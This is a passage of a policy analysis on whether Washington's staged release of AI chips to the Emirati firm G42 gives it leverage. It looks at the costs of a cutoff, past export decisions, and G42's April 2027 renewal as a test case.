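rather than 100,000. A threat to stop deliveries therefore works best alongside a believable promise to continue them. Gulf governments had reason to doubt that promise in November 2026. According to Hancock, they worried that the turmoil at Nvidia would make Washington more reluctant to approve exports, which has nothing to do with how G42 screens its customers.

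Deliveries have not followed this schedule. After a first approval for up to 35,000 chips, G42 was allowed to buy chips for nine months without a published limit. By early December it had not confirmed that even the first 200 megawatts of its 5-gigawatt campus were running, so it almost certainly still hopes to receive far more chips than it has installed. If the reasoning behind the schedule is right, Washington's leverage over the company is now close to its peak.

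### What a cutoff would cost the United States

American chipmakers would lose sales if Washington withheld the next delivery. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* cites a Wall Street Journal report in which experts estimated that the July 2026 change to chip access could be worth billions of dollars. But while chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell G42's order to another customer, so it would lose much less than the order's value. The loss would grow if supply caught up with demand.

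The companies that planned to use the chips in Abu Dhabi would find them harder to replace. OpenAI is the campus's anchor tenant, according to NDTV, and TNW puts the cost of its Stargate site there at $30 billion. BIS could hold back G42's chips and still let Oracle import its own. But if G42 owns the chips that OpenAI uses, as Epoch AI thinks likely, a penalty against G42 would also leave OpenAI short of computing power.

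Withholding a delivery would also put Emirati investment at risk. Under the dollar-for-dollar matching that NDTV reported, withholding $1 billion of chips would release the UAE from $1 billion of investment. The UAE has separately promised $1.4 trillion over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year. It has not divided that sum into specific projects, so it could slow its investment without openly breaking its promise. But Emirati funds also invest to make money, which would give them reason to keep good American assets during a dispute over chips.

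The biggest drawback of withholding a delivery may be the harm to Washington's alliance with the UAE. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, described the UAE as increasingly important to Washington's strategy toward Iran. According to The Jerusalem Post, Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, and other Emirati officials approached the White House about chips soon after the American campaign began. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major American defense partner in 2016. The officials linked military help to chips when they asked for access, and they might well do so again if they lost that access.

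BIS could limit the strain by restricting only G42. The July rule gives the Emirati government access to military equipment, satellites and chips through entries separate from G42's, so its armed forces could keep all three even if G42 lost its chips. However, the penalty would still fall on a company that Tahnoon chairs.

A smaller penalty can deter more than a larger one because it would hurt both sides less and is therefore easier to believe. If G42 has 200,000 chips still to come and sees a 10% chance that a breach would lead Washington to stop all of them, its expected loss is 20,000 chips. If it instead sees an 80% chance that Washington would withhold a fifth of them, its expected loss is 32,000.

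With individual licences, BIS can impose a partial penalty by approving fewer chips or taking longer over the next application. To impose one on G42, it would first have to bring back licensing for the company or write a limit into the July rule.

A cutoff will also do more damage as more American companies move into the campus. If this made Washington less willing to withhold chips, the chance of a cutoff would fall as the number of chips still to come fell. In the three-year schedule, if that chance dropped from 50% to 30% after the second delivery, the expected loss at that point would drop from 50,000 chips to 30,000.

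### What past decisions show about US resolve

Washington has held back chips from G42 under two presidents. The Biden administration slowed approvals for the UAE and considered putting G42 on the Entity List, according to Il Foglio. The Trump administration then made G42 wait until November 2025, although the company had told Semafor in October that its safeguards were ready.

These delays show that officials can refuse chips to a buyer they have not yet supplied, which is easier than stopping a series of deliveries already under way. In October 2025, no American tenant was waiting for G42 to fill half-empty data halls, and officials could withhold the chips without accusing anyone. To stop a later delivery, they would have to disrupt projects that the administration had promoted and explain to an ally what had gone wrong.

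G42 is not publicly known to have passed a check before any release of chips. The closest public evidence is testimony that State Department undersecretary Jacob Helberg gave at a House hearing in February 2026. According to TNW, he said that to the best of his knowledge G42 had cut its ties with China, and that officials had carried out thorough due diligence. The hearing did not produce a published test or result. BIS lifted the licence requirement five months later and did not mention the due diligence in its announcement.

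Helberg also rejected the suggestion that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips. That may be true, but saying so publicly weakens the threat to withhold the next delivery, because Washington will find it hard to convince the UAE that it would refuse a sale it says it wants.

No delay has been publicly linked to a failed check either. A US official connected the timing of the October 2025 licences to Emirati investment plans and gave no security reason for leaving G42 out. That month, the Financial Times revealed the 2022 intelligence assessment that G42 had passed technology to Huawei, which G42 denies. The Commerce Department approved G42's chips a few weeks later, with no visible delay from the publicity. Officials could have known of the assessment for years, and it concerned conduct from before G42 promised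 to break with Huawei, which makes the timing less damning.

The reasons that BIS published in the Federal Register were mostly about the alliance and investment, though officials might have run checks and kept the results secret. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, accepted that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but said this "doesn't necessarily mean they've demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure", according to The Jerusalem Post.

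Corporate nationality has mattered too. The eight American companies on the July list face no end date, while G42 has to become American or reapply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, also goes by nationality, covering Chinese companies wherever they operate. Nationality is a sensible guide to who can give a company orders, but G42 can't change its nationality by keeping better customer records.

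In August 2025, Trump loosened restrictions on some chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. The Arab Gulf States Institute wrote that the Gulf took this as a sign of a more accommodating and transactional approach. A Gulf government that sees US policy this way might expect to settle a violation by offering a new investment.

### The Southeast Asian comparison

Washington did accept commercial losses elsewhere in November 2026. Its remote-access rule also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a higher than normal risk of diversion. A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore*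 (2026). Dell and Supermicro passed the news on to buyers. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

This rule is the best recent evidence that the administration will restrict a profitable market over fears about China. The comparison with the UAE is imperfect because none of the four countries has the UAE's role in the war, and because the rule spared American companies much of the cost. Companies with a US headquarters or parent company can still get chips in those countries without a licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

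The new licence requirement also applies to whole countries, so a Malaysian data center needs a licence however careful it is. If G42 concluded from this that Washington cuts off buyers because of their location, it would have less reason to spend money on its own compliance. In the UAE, however, Washington treats buyers differently. Unlisted buyers there already needed licences before November, while G42 kept its exemption, so it still has that to lose.

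### How much chips can buy

Washington's leverage also depends on what it asks for. It could ask G42 to keep Chinese companies off its machines, or it could ask the UAE to turn away from China altogether. The UAE would give up far more by agreeing to the second, so the promise of chips is less likely to be enough.

Leber (2025), a political scientist at Tulane University, doubts that any amount of American investment or technology would make the Gulf states turn away from China. Lawfare published a more hopeful assessment, on the grounds that only the United States could supply advanced chips at scale. The two views are compatible if Washington keeps its demands narrow. G42 removed Huawei equipment and promised a monitoring system, but the UAE kept its wider trade with China. That record supports using chips to secure better controls inside data centers, but it gives little reason to expect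 a change in Emirati foreign policy.

### April 2027 as the next test

G42's approval expires on April 6, 2027, which will be a rare chance to see whether Washington will withhold chips, although a simple renewal would reveal little. BIS might renew G42's access because the threat of losing it had led the company to behave well, or because BIS would have renewed it however the company behaved.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington's threat to cut G42 off for a serious breach is real. The observer expects a renewal 85% of the time if the threat is real and 95% if it is empty, and a refusal on security grounds otherwise. A renewal would lower the observer's estimate that the threat is real only from 50% to about 47%, while a refusal on security grounds would raise it to 75%. The reasons officials publish could therefore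 be more informative than the renewal itself.

| Outcome | Bearing on the claim that staging gives leverage |
|---|---|
| BIS removes G42 before April because of a violation | Strong evidence for it, because Washington would have accepted the cost of a cutoff |
| BIS refuses or shortens the renewal because G42 failed a stated security test | Strong evidence for it |
| BIS renews and publishes the test that G42 passed | Some evidence for it, although nobody would know what a failure would have led to |
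| G42 becomes American-owned and BIS renews | Evidence that chips can buy a change of ownership, but not that checks affect deliveries |
| BIS renews without giving reasons | Slight evidence against it |
| Access lapses because a sale falls through or politics in Washington change | Evidence that Washington can withhold chips, but not that good conduct protects a buyer |
| A serious breach becomes public and deliveries continue | Strong evidence against it |

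G42's talks about selling a majority stake suggest that it already takes the deadline seriously, since few companies would consider giving up control to avoid a refusal they thought impossible. A rush of orders before April would also suggest that G42 doubted it would get a renewal, although each delivery would leave Washington with less to withhold.

A sale to American owners would use up much of this leverage. If BIS then gave G42 the same open-ended access as Microsoft or Oracle, it would give up the expiry date that had led to the sale. American courts would have more power over G42, but BIS would have no scheduled review of how the company had treated its customers. Another fixed-term approval would preserve that review but leave G42's lenders uncertain.

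A lapse in G42's exemption would mean less if BIS then approved similar quantities of chips for MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company whose applications BIS has promised to review favorably. Abu Dhabi would still get its chips, so observers would need to compare approvals across the UAE before treating the lapse as a serious penalty.

Export officials may not make the decision alone. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed its November rule. If they also shape the decision on G42, investment and the war could again matter more than G42's inventory. Congress could add pressure through pending chip-control bills, but Hancock quotes the view that its direct power is limited because the executive branch controls export licences.

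Humain may provide a clearer test later in 2027, when its planned deployments will almost certainly require another licence. If Humain has used its first chips by then, BIS will have a record to judge when it decides the application. If BIS approved fewer chips because of a stated fault in that record, and more once Humain had corrected it, this would be the Gulf's first public example of staged release working as its supporters describe.
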